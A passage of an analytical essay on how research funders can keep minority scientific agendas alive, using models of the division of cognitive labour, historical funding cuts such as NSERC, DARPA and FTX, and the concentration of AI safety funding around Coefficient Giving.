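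Scientists may not need to be selfless to split up like this. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. An ambitious chemist then has a reason to leave the crowded method for the empty one. With the original ceilings, 15 chemists would settle on the favourite and five on the other, giving a 76 per cent chance of success, close to the best possible. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses a similar argument to explain why science gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens argues that this rule allocates researchers efficiently when repeating a discovery would be worth little.

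Ambition works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers methods whose chances of success rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as more people work on them. Suppose 40 chemists all use the favourite method, so each has a 1.5 per cent chance of the prize. The other method needs ten people to reach its maximum 30 per cent chance of success. One person who switched alone would have a 0.8 per cent chance and would do better to stay with the favourite. Five who switched together would have a 3 per cent chance each. Kitcher concludes that it can help if laboratory heads take their students with them when they change direction. A concentrated bet can likewise bring several people into an abandoned agenda at once, whereas small grants leave each of them to decide whether to go first.

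### Objections to the models

These results depend on scientists knowing a lot about each other. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one. When everyone could see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves well. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each scientist see only the choices of those nearby. As the visible area shrank, more of them chose the easy project because each underestimated how many others were already on it, and eventually nobody worked on the hard one.

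Disagreement about how hard the projects were caused smaller errors, putting between 1 and 12 per cent of the 500 scientists on the wrong project. In smaller communities the error could be in the opposite direction. With only 50 scientists, about 17 per cent wrongly moved from the easy project to the hard one.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a project has an objective chance of success between 0 and 1. Phlogiston chemistry could never have explained chemical reactions, so its true chance was zero. They think the probabilities in these models are best understood as bets that a scientific community is willing to make. This is a fair criticism of the models as descriptions of science, but it matters less to a funder, who has to choose projects without knowing which ones cannot succeed.

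Strevens accepts that his mechanism can fail, and his later *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the priority rule might fail to send scientists to the right projects. Researchers also disagree about how much originality a field needs. In another model by Weisberg and Muldoon, scientists did best when they all explored new approaches. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames that result on implausible modelling choices and defends a division between scientists who explore and scientists who follow. If she is right, a funder need not worry that most of its researchers work on popular topics, as long as some work on less popular ones.

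The objection about information is the most useful one for funders. A scientist rarely knows how many people are working on each approach, but an agency that receives most of a field's applications could count them. It could then see when an agenda was down to its last two groups and act before they closed. The agency would have to do this deliberately, whether it funded small grants or a big bet.

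### How early agreement can bury a true theory

Research on stomach ulcers shows what can happen when nearly everyone leaves an idea at once. In the early twentieth century, doctors took both stomach acid and bacteria seriously as possible causes of ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. The study looked careful, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory.

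John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently successfully. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. The bacterial theory of ulcers did not recover until Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 and, with Barry Marshall, linked them to the disease. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria to demonstrate the link, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

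Philosophers have simulated this kind of failure. In their simulations, a group of scientists chooses between two treatments, one of them slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then shares the results. If the better treatment has a run of bad luck early on, everybody may drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups in which everyone sees everyone's results make this error more often than groups in which each person hears from only a couple of neighbours. This is sometimes called the Zollman effect, after the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Scientists who are slow to change their minds also help prevent the error, because they keep testing the unpopular option. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree, so disagreement is useful only for a while.

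The effect is strongest when the two options are hard to tell apart. When one is clearly better, nearly every group finds it, and restricting communication only slows everyone down. Critics therefore doubt that scientists should share less. Paying someone to keep testing the unpopular option would give much the same protection without hiding anyone's results.

A funder might also pay to repeat the studies that turned a field against an idea. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication because researchers who come second get little or no credit. If so, a mistaken negative result like Palmer's can stand for years because checking it isn't worth anyone's time.

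### A model of survival

These models concern how people choose projects. A separate question is how many funded groups an agenda needs to get through a bad period. Suppose *k* groups work on it, and each has an independent probability *p* of lasting until the end, still doing competent work and training successors. All *k* groups fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the agenda survives with probability

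1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A hypothetical funder has 100 units of money and ten agendas it could support. Under the broad policy, it gives one unit to each of 100 small groups, ten on each agenda, and each group has an independent 10 per cent chance of lasting. An agenda survives if at least one of its groups lasts, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so on average 6.5 of the ten agendas survive. Under the concentrated policy, the funder gives 20 units to each of five large groups, each on a different agenda. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, 4.5 agendas survive on average.

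Breadth does better here, but not by a comfortable margin. If the small groups' chance fell from 10 to 5 per cent, only 4.0 agendas would survive. The two policies do equally well when *p* is about 0.058. The better policy can therefore depend on whether a small group's chance is one in ten or one in twenty, and a funder is unlikely to know the chance that precisely.

The even spread is also unrealistic, since researchers who choose their own topics tend to cluster. Suppose one agenda has 55 of the 100 small groups, the next three have 20, ten and five, four more have two each, and the last two have one each. Each group still has a 10 per cent chance of lasting.

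| How the funder spends its 100 units | Chance that each group lasts | Agendas that survive on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small groups, ten on each agenda | 10% | 6.5 |
| The same, in harsher conditions | 5% | 4.0 |
| 100 small groups, spread unevenly | 10% | 3.9 |
| Five large groups on five agendas | 90% | 4.5 |

Clustering alone turns the broad policy from the better choice into the worse one. Most of the money goes to an agenda that was in no danger. Its 55 groups give it a 99.7 per cent chance of survival, but 30 would have given it 96 per cent. An agenda with two groups has a 19 per cent chance, and one with a single group has a 10 per cent chance. At this value of *p*, an agenda needs seven groups to have a better than even chance. Breadth therefore gives the least protection to the agendas with the fewest groups, which are the ones we are worried about.

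A concentrated bet would help such an agenda only if the funder picked it. If the funder chose five of the ten agendas at random, an agenda with two groups would survive 45 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as under the broad policy. If it chose the five most popular, only one of the four agendas with two groups would be funded, and neither of the two agendas with one group would be. An average of 4.5 agendas would survive either way, so the average alone is a poor guide to whether unpopular agendas survive.

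The funder could also give 10 units to one medium-sized group on each of the ten agendas. This beats both of the other policies if a group of that size has more than about a 65 per cent chance of lasting, which seems quite plausible if a group with twice the money has a 90 per cent chance. The original comparison mixes up how many agendas to cover with how many groups to fund on each. But to cover every agenda with a group of decent size, somebody has to draw up the list of agendas and defend the unpopular ones.

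### When small grants are too small

In the model, every small group has at least some chance of lasting. But if a group needs at least three units to make progress and the funder gives each group one, *p* falls to zero and no agendas survive, however many groups there are. The funder could fix this by funding 30 groups, three per agenda, with about 3.3 units each. If that gave each group a 30 per cent chance of lasting, 6.6 agendas would survive on average, slightly more than under the original broad policy.

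The threshold applies to a group's total budget and differs between fields, so the same size of grant can keep one agenda alive and do nothing for another. It may be enough for a professor with a university salary but useless to a researcher at an independent institute who has to pay rent and wages out of it.

### When groups fail together

The formula assumes that groups fail independently. A common shock, such as a budget cut or a donor's collapse, breaks that assumption. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a shock ends every grant at once, the average number of agendas that survive under the broad policy falls from 6.5 to 5.2. Adding groups doesn't reduce this risk, because even an agenda with 1,000 groups would still have a 20 per cent chance of losing them all.

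A second funder helps more. Suppose two funders each support half of the groups on every agenda, and each has an independent 20 per cent risk of collapse. The average rises only slightly, from 5.2 to 5.5 agendas. Most of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of losing every agenda to a funding collapse, which falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

A shock to an agenda's reputation can have the same effect even if the agenda loses no money. Palmer's paper counted against every group that studied stomach bacteria, no matter how many separate grants supported them.

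Real funding records look better than these examples if we ignore shared risk. At average Discovery Grant renewal rates, a researcher who has won a first grant has roughly a 45 per cent chance of twenty years of unbroken funding. If failures were independent, an agenda with two such researchers would have a 70 per cent chance of keeping at least one of them funded throughout, and an agenda with ten would be almost certain to. But when a topic loses favour, panels are likely to mark down all of its researchers together, so the calculation is most misleading for minority agendas.

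### How reviewers mark unusual proposals

The selector affects both how many groups on an agenda get funded and whether they fail together. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The random assignment rules out the explanation that harsh reviewers had received the weaker proposals in their own fields.

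The second finding complicates the usual advice to send an unusual proposal to the people who know most about it. Specialists can spot real flaws that outsiders miss, so their lower marks may be accurate. But if they mark both good and bad work more harshly than other reviewers do, a proposal sent to them is at a disadvantage against competitors sent to more lenient reviewers.

*Evaluating Novelty* (2017) examines how panels choose research and development projects and finds that moderate novelty increases the share of the requested money that a project receives, while too much reduces it. The make-up of the panel may matter too. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm, and concludes that a mix of expertise helps evaluators recognise promising innovations. This result may not carry over to research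 agendas, which are much harder to test than engineering designs.

Nesvisky (2016) summarises research by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, who defined novel papers as those that combine existing knowledge in unprecedented ways. They found that highly novel papers had less impact than others at first but more later, which weakens the case for caution about novelty. An NSERC panel considers contributions from the past six years, so a researcher with a five-year grant may have to apply for renewal before other scientists have noticed their best work.

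These studies are about novel work, so they don't quite cover minority agendas, which can be old. Neural networks had been around for decades by 2003, and reviewers who rejected them thought the approach had already failed. Bacteria had been a suspected cause of ulcers since the nineteenth century. Reviewers may be even harder on an old idea with a bad reputation than on a strange new one, since its reputation gives them a reason to reject it. They may also know more about the old idea and be right to reject it more often. The studies show that panels can undervalue unusual work, but they don't measure how much panels undervalue work that has gone out of fashion.

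### Why many grants can amount to a few decisions

If one panel awards 200 grants, they are not 200 independent bets, because the same people chose them all with the same ideas about what is promising. Suppose ten groups on one agenda apply, each with a 10 per cent chance of funding. If reviewers judged each group separately, the chance that at least one was funded would be 65 per cent. If the panel in effect made one judgement about the topic and applied it to all ten, the groups would all be funded or all be rejected, and the chance would be only 10 per cent.

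Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that a set of correlated ones is worth. For *m* decisions with an average correlation of *ρ* between them, it is

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one decision doesn't help us predict the next, and a correlation of 1 means that the decisions always agree. With 200 grants, the formula gives about 18 for a correlation of only 0.05 and five for a correlation of 0.2. The figure can't rise above 1/*ρ*, which is 20 for a correlation of 0.05, however many grants the panel awards. This is only a rough measure of diversity, but it shows why adding more grants soon stops helping if the panel follows the same consensus in choosing them all.

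Adding funders may not solve the problem, since Madsen found that private and public funders in Denmark tended to favour the same topics. Letting researchers change topic after winning a grant, as NSERC does, may help more because the panel doesn't have to approve of the new topic. This protection comes from the freedom attached to the grants, so a programme with very few recipients could offer it too.

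### Lotteries and single champions

A partial lottery reduces the influence of consensus on funding by limiting what reviewers decide. They reject unsound proposals, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and leave the rest to a draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a draw since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants for potentially transformative research. Reviewers check that proposals are viable and fit that description, and the council picks the winners at random from those that pass.

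Suppose half of the proposals in a funding lottery win. If two groups on a minority agenda enter, at least one wins 75 per cent of the time, whatever reviewers think of the agenda's prospects. But both must first pass review to enter. A good group with an unpopular idea should pass if reviewers screen for competence, but if they screen for promise, the lottery will include only proposals that most experts already like.

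Lotteries are much better at starting work than at sustaining it. A group that had won its first five-year grant would have to win three more draws to get twenty unbroken years of funding. Its chance of doing so would be 12.5 per cent at even odds, compared with roughly 45 per cent at Discovery Grant renewal rates. A funder that wants a lottery to keep an agenda alive should therefore make the grants long, or use the draw only for first grants and judge renewals on competence.

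A single-champion scheme lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. In its Villum Experiment programme, the Villum Foundation, a Danish charity, gives reviewers a "golden ticket" that can secure funding for a proposal. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 6. The first gets 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2, and the second gets 4 from everybody. An ordinary panel would prefer the second because its average is higher, 4.0 against 3.6. With golden tickets, either reviewer who gave the first proposal a 6 could fund it.

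Tickets are scarce, however, and a reviewer who likes a proposal may prefer another. Suppose that one expert in five favours an agenda, and that a reviewer who favours it will spend their only ticket on it one time in three. With five reviewers, the agenda then has a 29 per cent chance of getting a ticket, compared with about a 6 per cent chance of winning a majority vote. CIFAR's decision to back Hinton's group on Silverman's recommendation somewhat resembled the use of such a ticket.

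Both the New Zealand and the Danish schemes are too young to show whether they can keep an agenda alive through decades of disfavour. A lottery also funds some ideas that nobody strongly believes in. A champion may back a friend or a fashionable idea, and because one supporter is enough, there may be nobody to object. Villum removes applicants' names before review, which makes favouritism harder, but in a field with only two or three groups a reviewer can often guess who wrote the proposal.

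## What a fall in money does to each

When a budget falls, a funder of many small grants can cut each one slightly, while a funder of a few large programmes usually has to end some of them. The record mostly fits this pattern, but how a funder distributes the cut, and whether it keeps its existing commitments, can matter more than how many grants it gives.

### Canada's cuts in the 1990s

In 1995 the Canadian government, deep in debt, cancelled the 1.5 per cent yearly increases it had promised to the research councils. The Computing Research Association's *Science funding in Canada cut sharply* reported that NSERC faced a 13 per cent reduction by 1997–98. The actual fall was 14 per cent over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Canada's Physicists Hope to Reverse Recent Losses through Funding Reshuffle* (1998). The government largely reversed it in 1998 by adding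 $71 million (all NSERC sums here are in Canadian dollars).

NSERC protected individual Discovery Grants from most of the cut. It spent about $182 million on them in 1994–95 and $187 million in 1997–98, not adjusted for inflation, while spending on the rest of the Discovery programme fell from about $104 million to $59 million. It also closed some other programmes. *Federal policies create crisis in university research funding*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), reports that NSERC ended its Collaborative Project Grants in October 1995 but honoured those it had already awarded.

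Success rates also stayed within a 15 per cent band from 1978 to 2007, according to NSERC's *Report of the International Review Committee on the Discovery Grants Program* (2008). Inflation probably accounted for nearly all of what the average grant holder lost.

Some disciplines did much worse because NSERC was also moving money between them. Its "reallocations exercise", created in 1991, made disciplines compete for part of the Discovery budget. In the 1994 round, three of the four physics panels and the mathematics panel each lost 8.5 per cent, the most the rules allowed. The losing panels became more selective and made smaller grants. In general physics, renewed grants averaged 87 per cent of their former value, the lowest figure for any panel. One physicist complained that people no longer felt able to take on speculative research, and another worried that a weakened discipline would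 look even worse in the next round.

Computing was among the disciplines that gained in 1994, by more than 5 per cent. Canada's neural network researchers were therefore in a favoured discipline when the general cut came, and Hinton's grant rose in 1996. Their survival is only weak evidence that base funding protects a minority agenda when budgets fall.

Nobody seems to have tracked the people who lost their grants in those years. But NSERC's 2008 review found that academics who fail once or twice usually stop applying. They probably get little money elsewhere, because other Canadian funders informally treat a Discovery Grant as a qualification. The number of grant holders later grew from about 7,600 in 1998–99 to 10,300 in 2007–08, mainly because universities hired new people. So a funder that responds to a brief cut by refusing more applicants may lose some of them permanently. Smaller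 grants keep them funded, provided the grants stay above the minimum viable scale.

### Grants that ended early in the United States

Funding many people also gives a hostile politician a long list of grants to mock. According to the blog post *Way before Preston Manning became the patron saint of Canadian scientists*, a Canadian member of parliament tried to discredit NSERC's grants in 1995 by picking out one on hummingbird behaviour and another on Lie theory. The politician's staff thought Lie theory was a theory of lying, but it is a branch of mathematics named after Sophus Lie.

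American officials went much further in 2025 by ending grants that were already running. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) reports that the NIH, which funds medical research, terminated 2,291 active grants between February and August. The grants were worth US$5.08 billion, and the NIH withdrew the US$2.45 billion that researchers had not yet spent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) terminated 1,752 grants worth US$1.4 billion, according to *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026), a summary of the agency's data by the commercial site Granted.

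The losses depended heavily on subject, unlike the general cuts in Canada. NSF's education directorate alone lost 839 of the 1,752 grants. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* includes a terminated grant whose description mentioned the "diversity" of certain cells. The administration had flagged that word as a problem, though the reason for the termination is unclear. Spreading money over thousands of researchers doesn't protect a subject if somebody above the agency can sort the grants by topic. A five-year grant also protects its holder for the full five years only if the funder honours it.

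Many of the researchers later got their money back. Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026), from a project that tracks the terminations, put the NIH's total lost funding at US$518 million. Its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) put the NSF's at US$693 million. The NIH figure is presumably so far below US$2.45 billion mainly because the agency reinstated or unfroze grants, though the two NIH counts also use different methods. In June, Scott and Ross's *NIH data updates* (2026) added 151 reinstated grants, 110 frozen ones and 17 terminations to the tally. Even when a group's grant is reinstated, the delay can do lasting damage.

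### What a gap of a few months does

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the R01, the NIH's main research grant. An R01 usually runs for four or five years, and its holder can then apply to renew it. The researchers looked only at grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 and were eventually renewed. This let them separate the effect of waiting for money from the effect of losing it. In about a fifth of these cases, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money ran out, and the median gap was 88 days.

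The study used payroll records from 33 universities to identify who worked in each laboratory, and tax and census records to find out what happened to them. It then compared people's careers after a funding gap with those of people in similar laboratories that had no gap.

In laboratories with only one R01, a gap in funding made members 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent, more likely to have no job in the United States, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people it pushed out of American jobs seem to have left the country, and most of them published less. Members who kept working in the United States earned 20 per cent less than people in laboratories without a gap.

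Gaps in funding made graduate students and postdocs 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no American job, but had no measurable effect on professors. A gap therefore tends to leave the professor in place and remove the successors, which is the loss that most harms a minority agenda.

The results held when Tham and colleagues allowed for how many times researchers had resubmitted their applications. This matters because a gap became 12 percentage points more likely with each resubmission, so the delayed laboratories might have been weaker to begin with. But among laboratories with one R01, those that later had a gap had been publishing more papers than the others, about 12 a year against nine. The study covers only American biomedical research, and it leaves out laboratories that never got their grant back, which presumably fared worse.

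These laboratories had about eight members each, so three percentage points is also only about one extra person out of work for every four laboratories that had a gap. But that count leaves out people who moved to another university laboratory, who are also lost to an agenda if the new laboratory works on something else.

A laboratory in a popular field can replace a postdoc who leaves by hiring from a competitor, but a minority agenda may have no competitors. Suppose only two junior people know how to make a method work, and a funding gap gives each a 25 per cent chance of leaving. The agenda then has a 44 per cent chance of losing at least one of them and a 6 per cent chance of losing both. If both leave, the professor has to train somebody from scratch, which can take as long as a doctorate, and will have few results to show at the next renewal. A three-month gap can therefore set the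 agenda back five years, or end it if the professor is close to retirement.

Money that arrives late may not help. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving as soon as the money looks uncertain. One laboratory head told Tham and his colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the funding came through. Universities sometimes offer bridge money, but the scientists Tham's team interviewed said it was usually too little to keep staff.

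A second grant did help when funding was interrupted. In laboratories with more than one R01, the gaps had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings, presumably because the second grant paid the staff while the first was late. Fortin and Currie's comparison of impact could not detect this benefit.

### A programme whose managers lost faith in AI

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme that paid for faster chips, new kinds of computer, AI software and military uses of all three. It cost more than US$1 billion over ten years, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. By the end of 1985 it was supporting 92 projects at 60 institutions (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). American AI researchers had few other funders, because DARPA had provided most of the country's support for AI since the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding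 a Revolution* (1999).

The programme's early trouble was a general budget cut. The government had asked Congress for US$142 million for 1986, but deficit reduction and an earmark for an unrelated computing centre left US$104 million to spend. The managers in charge of AI spread the loss evenly, so that Carnegie Mellon University, for example, bought one self-driving vehicle instead of five. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on new computers, instead carried out what he later called a "ruthless triage". He cut spending on prototypes by less than 4 per cent and on the rest of his programme by 86 per cent, and he dropped two experimental machines at Columbia University.

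Both methods kept Strategic Computing going. AI fell out of favour later, when the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. Schwartz thought that AI was possible in principle but lacked the ideas and the computing power to get much further, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He cut his office's spending on AI and robotics from US$47 million in 1987 to less than US$31 million in 1989, even though Strategic Computing received US$132 million in 1988, its highest allocation ever. He favoured parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors.

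AI thus lost about a third of its money from this office in two years because the selector had changed. NSERC's rules had limited Canadian physics' loss to 8.5 per cent in one round, even though some scientists thought the field's best years were over. The comparison slightly overstates the protection NSERC gave, because its limit applied to a whole discipline. A physics panel could still have ended all funding for one unpopular line of work within physics.

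What happened to each contractor depended partly on whether anyone else wanted its work. The aerospace company Martin Marietta had spent more than US$13 million of DARPA's money on a self-driving vehicle, but the army took little interest in it. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, and the company stopped work that winter. Battle-planning software survived, apparently because the army liked it and was already taking it over. In a harsh review, Schwartz told Carnegie Mellon's researchers that he saw no new ideas, yet he increased the budget for the university's self-driving vehicles. Roland and Shiman attribute the increase partly to the prestige of one professor, Takeo Kanade.

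Schwartz also funded neural networks, which the programme had previously neglected, using the same power to revive this line of research that had let him abandon another. Research that loses funding can also recover, as when Schwartz's superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991.

### When one donor disappears

The FTX Future Fund funded work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least US$100 million that year, and possibly as much as US$1 billion. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's whole team resigned and said the fund probably could not honour the grants it had promised.

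EA Forum puts the fund's grants at around US$100 million. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, a secondary compilation, lists 262 grants totalling US$132 million, of which about US$32 million was for AI safety. It also reports that about US$160 million in promised grants never arrived. That is more than the total grants it lists, so the two figures probably cover different things, and it is unclear how much of the unpaid money was meant for AI safety. Grantees who had already been paid also worried about losing the money, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover its recent gifts.

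With 262 grants, the fund looked well spread, but every grant depended on one fortune, so the collapse was a common shock.

Open Philanthropy, a larger foundation with similar interests, filled part of the gap. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited applications from people and organisations that had lost Future Fund money. One applicant asked whether to list the unpaid grant money or the expenses it should have covered, such as salaries. Open Philanthropy spent US$753,162 on helping individual grantees change careers, and supported organisations separately. Career grants are humane, but they don't keep the original agenda going when they help a researcher move into a different kind of work.

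A rescue of this kind needs a second funder with similar interests but a different source of wealth. That funder also makes its own choices, so an agenda that had appealed only to the Future Fund's staff would have had to win over the new funder within weeks, while the agenda's researchers were looking for other jobs.

### Rules to set before the money falls

A funder can decide in advance how it will share out a loss. Suppose it spends US$10 million a year on 100 groups, at US$100,000 each. Grants last five years, so 20 end every year, and the funder normally renews 15 and gives the other five to newcomers. The table shows how many groups would have funding the following year if the funder's income fell by 20 per cent, and if the funder collapsed.

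| Rule | After a 20 per cent cut | After the funder collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Cut every grant equally | 100 groups on $80,000 | None |
| Renew old groups, admit no newcomers and share the remaining loss | 95 groups on about $84,000 | None |
| Honour current grants in full, paying yearly | 80 groups on $100,000 | None |
| Pay each five-year grant in full at the start | 96 groups on $100,000 | 80 groups on $100,000 |
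| Hold a reserve of $20 million | 100 groups on $100,000 | None, unless somebody else holds the reserve |

**Equal cuts** keep every agenda going if groups can manage on $80,000. If they need $90,000, all 100 fall below their minimum viable scale, and the funder would do better to fund 80 of them fully. But then somebody has to choose the 80, and an unpopular agenda will probably do badly.

**Protecting renewals** keeps trained people at work but shuts out new groups. That trade-off is reasonable for a year or two. Over ten years, it would leave the agenda with the same ageing groups.

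**Honouring current grants** uses up all the remaining money in this example, so none of the 20 groups whose grants end that year can renew. An agenda with two groups could disappear because both grants happened to end in the same year. The danger is smaller if the cut comes slowly. NSERC lost about 5 per cent a year in the 1990s. At that rate, this funder would lose five of its 20 places each year. The funder can also reduce the danger by staggering renewals for groups on the same agenda.

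**Paying up front** costs no more per year once the system is running, because 20 new grants of $500,000 also add up to $10 million. After a 20 per cent cut, the funder would start 16 grants instead of 20, and the other 80 groups would already have their money. If the cut lasted five years, the number of groups would still fall to 80, but the groups losing their funding would have had time to look for other support. Switching to this system would cost an extra $20 million over four years, because the funder would have to finish paying for its old grants while paying for new ones in full. It would also be harder to stop funding a group that no longer did useful work.

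The same $20 million in **a reserve** would cover a 20 per cent shortfall for ten years. A reserve protects much better than up-front payment against a partial cut, because the funder can send money wherever there is a shortfall. Up-front payment protects better against a donor going bankrupt or a government breaking its promises, because the funder has already paid the money out. A reserve can also cover gaps between grants cheaply. The median laboratory with a single R01 spent $13,900 a month on staff, so paying them through an 88-day gap would cost about $40,000. The funder would have to promise that money before the old grant ran out, while the staff were still there.

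None of these rules helps much when the selector turns against an agenda, since a manager like Schwartz could spend a reserve on parallel computers as easily as he could a yearly budget. A limit on how much any field can lose in one round, like the one NSERC used in 1994, slows the damage. A funder could go further and promise to keep funding two competent groups on each agenda until outside reviewers agreed it was finished. With ten agendas, that would commit $2 million of the $10 million. Some researchers would then describe their work as a separate agenda to qualify, so the funder would need someone with no stake in the result to draw up the list of agendas.

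## What each would keep alive in AI safety

AI safety has plenty of money in late 2026 but relies heavily on one foundation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Sums are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.

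### Who pays for safety research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders outside the AI companies. Many of its figures are estimates, and several of the 2026 figures are the funders' own targets.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | $12,000 to $160M |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Not published |
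| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Not published |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | $100,000 to $15M |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | About $550,000 on average |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45M | Not published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Not published |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Up to $5M |
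| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | $11M | Up to $200,000 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | $10M | Not published |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Up to $500,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Usually under $150,000 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply 54 per cent in 2026. Using its own total for 2025 would lower that year's share to 69 per cent. Both shares are rough, because two funders have no figure for 2025 and some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot to make grants. Not all of the money pays for research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025.

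The field is also less varied than the table suggests, because the same people provide the money for several of its rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for wealthy donors, and until this year its only large donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main round for 2026, Tallinn is giving $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, $29.0 million. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors gave over $200 million through it in 2025, about a fifth of what it directed to all causes.

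A group can appear to have broader funding than it does. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several supporters of a Californian research group, but Longterm Wiki (2026) records a single grant of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. If both refer to the same commitments, one funder supplied nearly all the money.

Governments pay for some research that the table leaves out. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a fund that awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research, as well as Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Canada's AI safety institute pledged up to $1 million (presumably Canadian) through CIFAR. This gives CIFAR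 a small part in funding AI safety, two decades after it backed neural networks.

The public money isn't steady. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round was due to open. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

None of these funders offers base funding in the Canadian sense. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and funded about 60, or roughly 7 per cent. A one-off round at grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of $30,303. A Discovery Grant is about the same size, but most of NSERC's applicants get one. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which mainly give small grants to applicants, together expect to give about $23 million in 2026, roughly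 1 per cent of the total in the table.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the oldest of the small-grants funds, closed in August. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all. Coefficient Giving's latest large grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, is more than four times as much. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* notes that Longview is also closing a fund for ordinary donors, so they have fewer places to give.

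### Money that depends on AI companies

Most of these donors made their money in technology, and some own part of the industry whose products they want to make safe. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example, since it holds a large stake in OpenAI. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, it announced Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. The announcement did not give the size of each stake, and the investors may have since sold or given away some of their shares. Moskovitz's Facebook shares would not protect him in an AI slump, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI.

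If a slump led the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences each to halve their giving, the total in the table would drop by about 39 per cent, even if every other funder gave as much as before. This scenario is a guess about donors' behaviour as well as share prices, because a rich donor can keep up grants by spending capital. But it shows how one event could reduce funding for groups that have several funders, much as the FTX collapse did by wiping out a single fortune.

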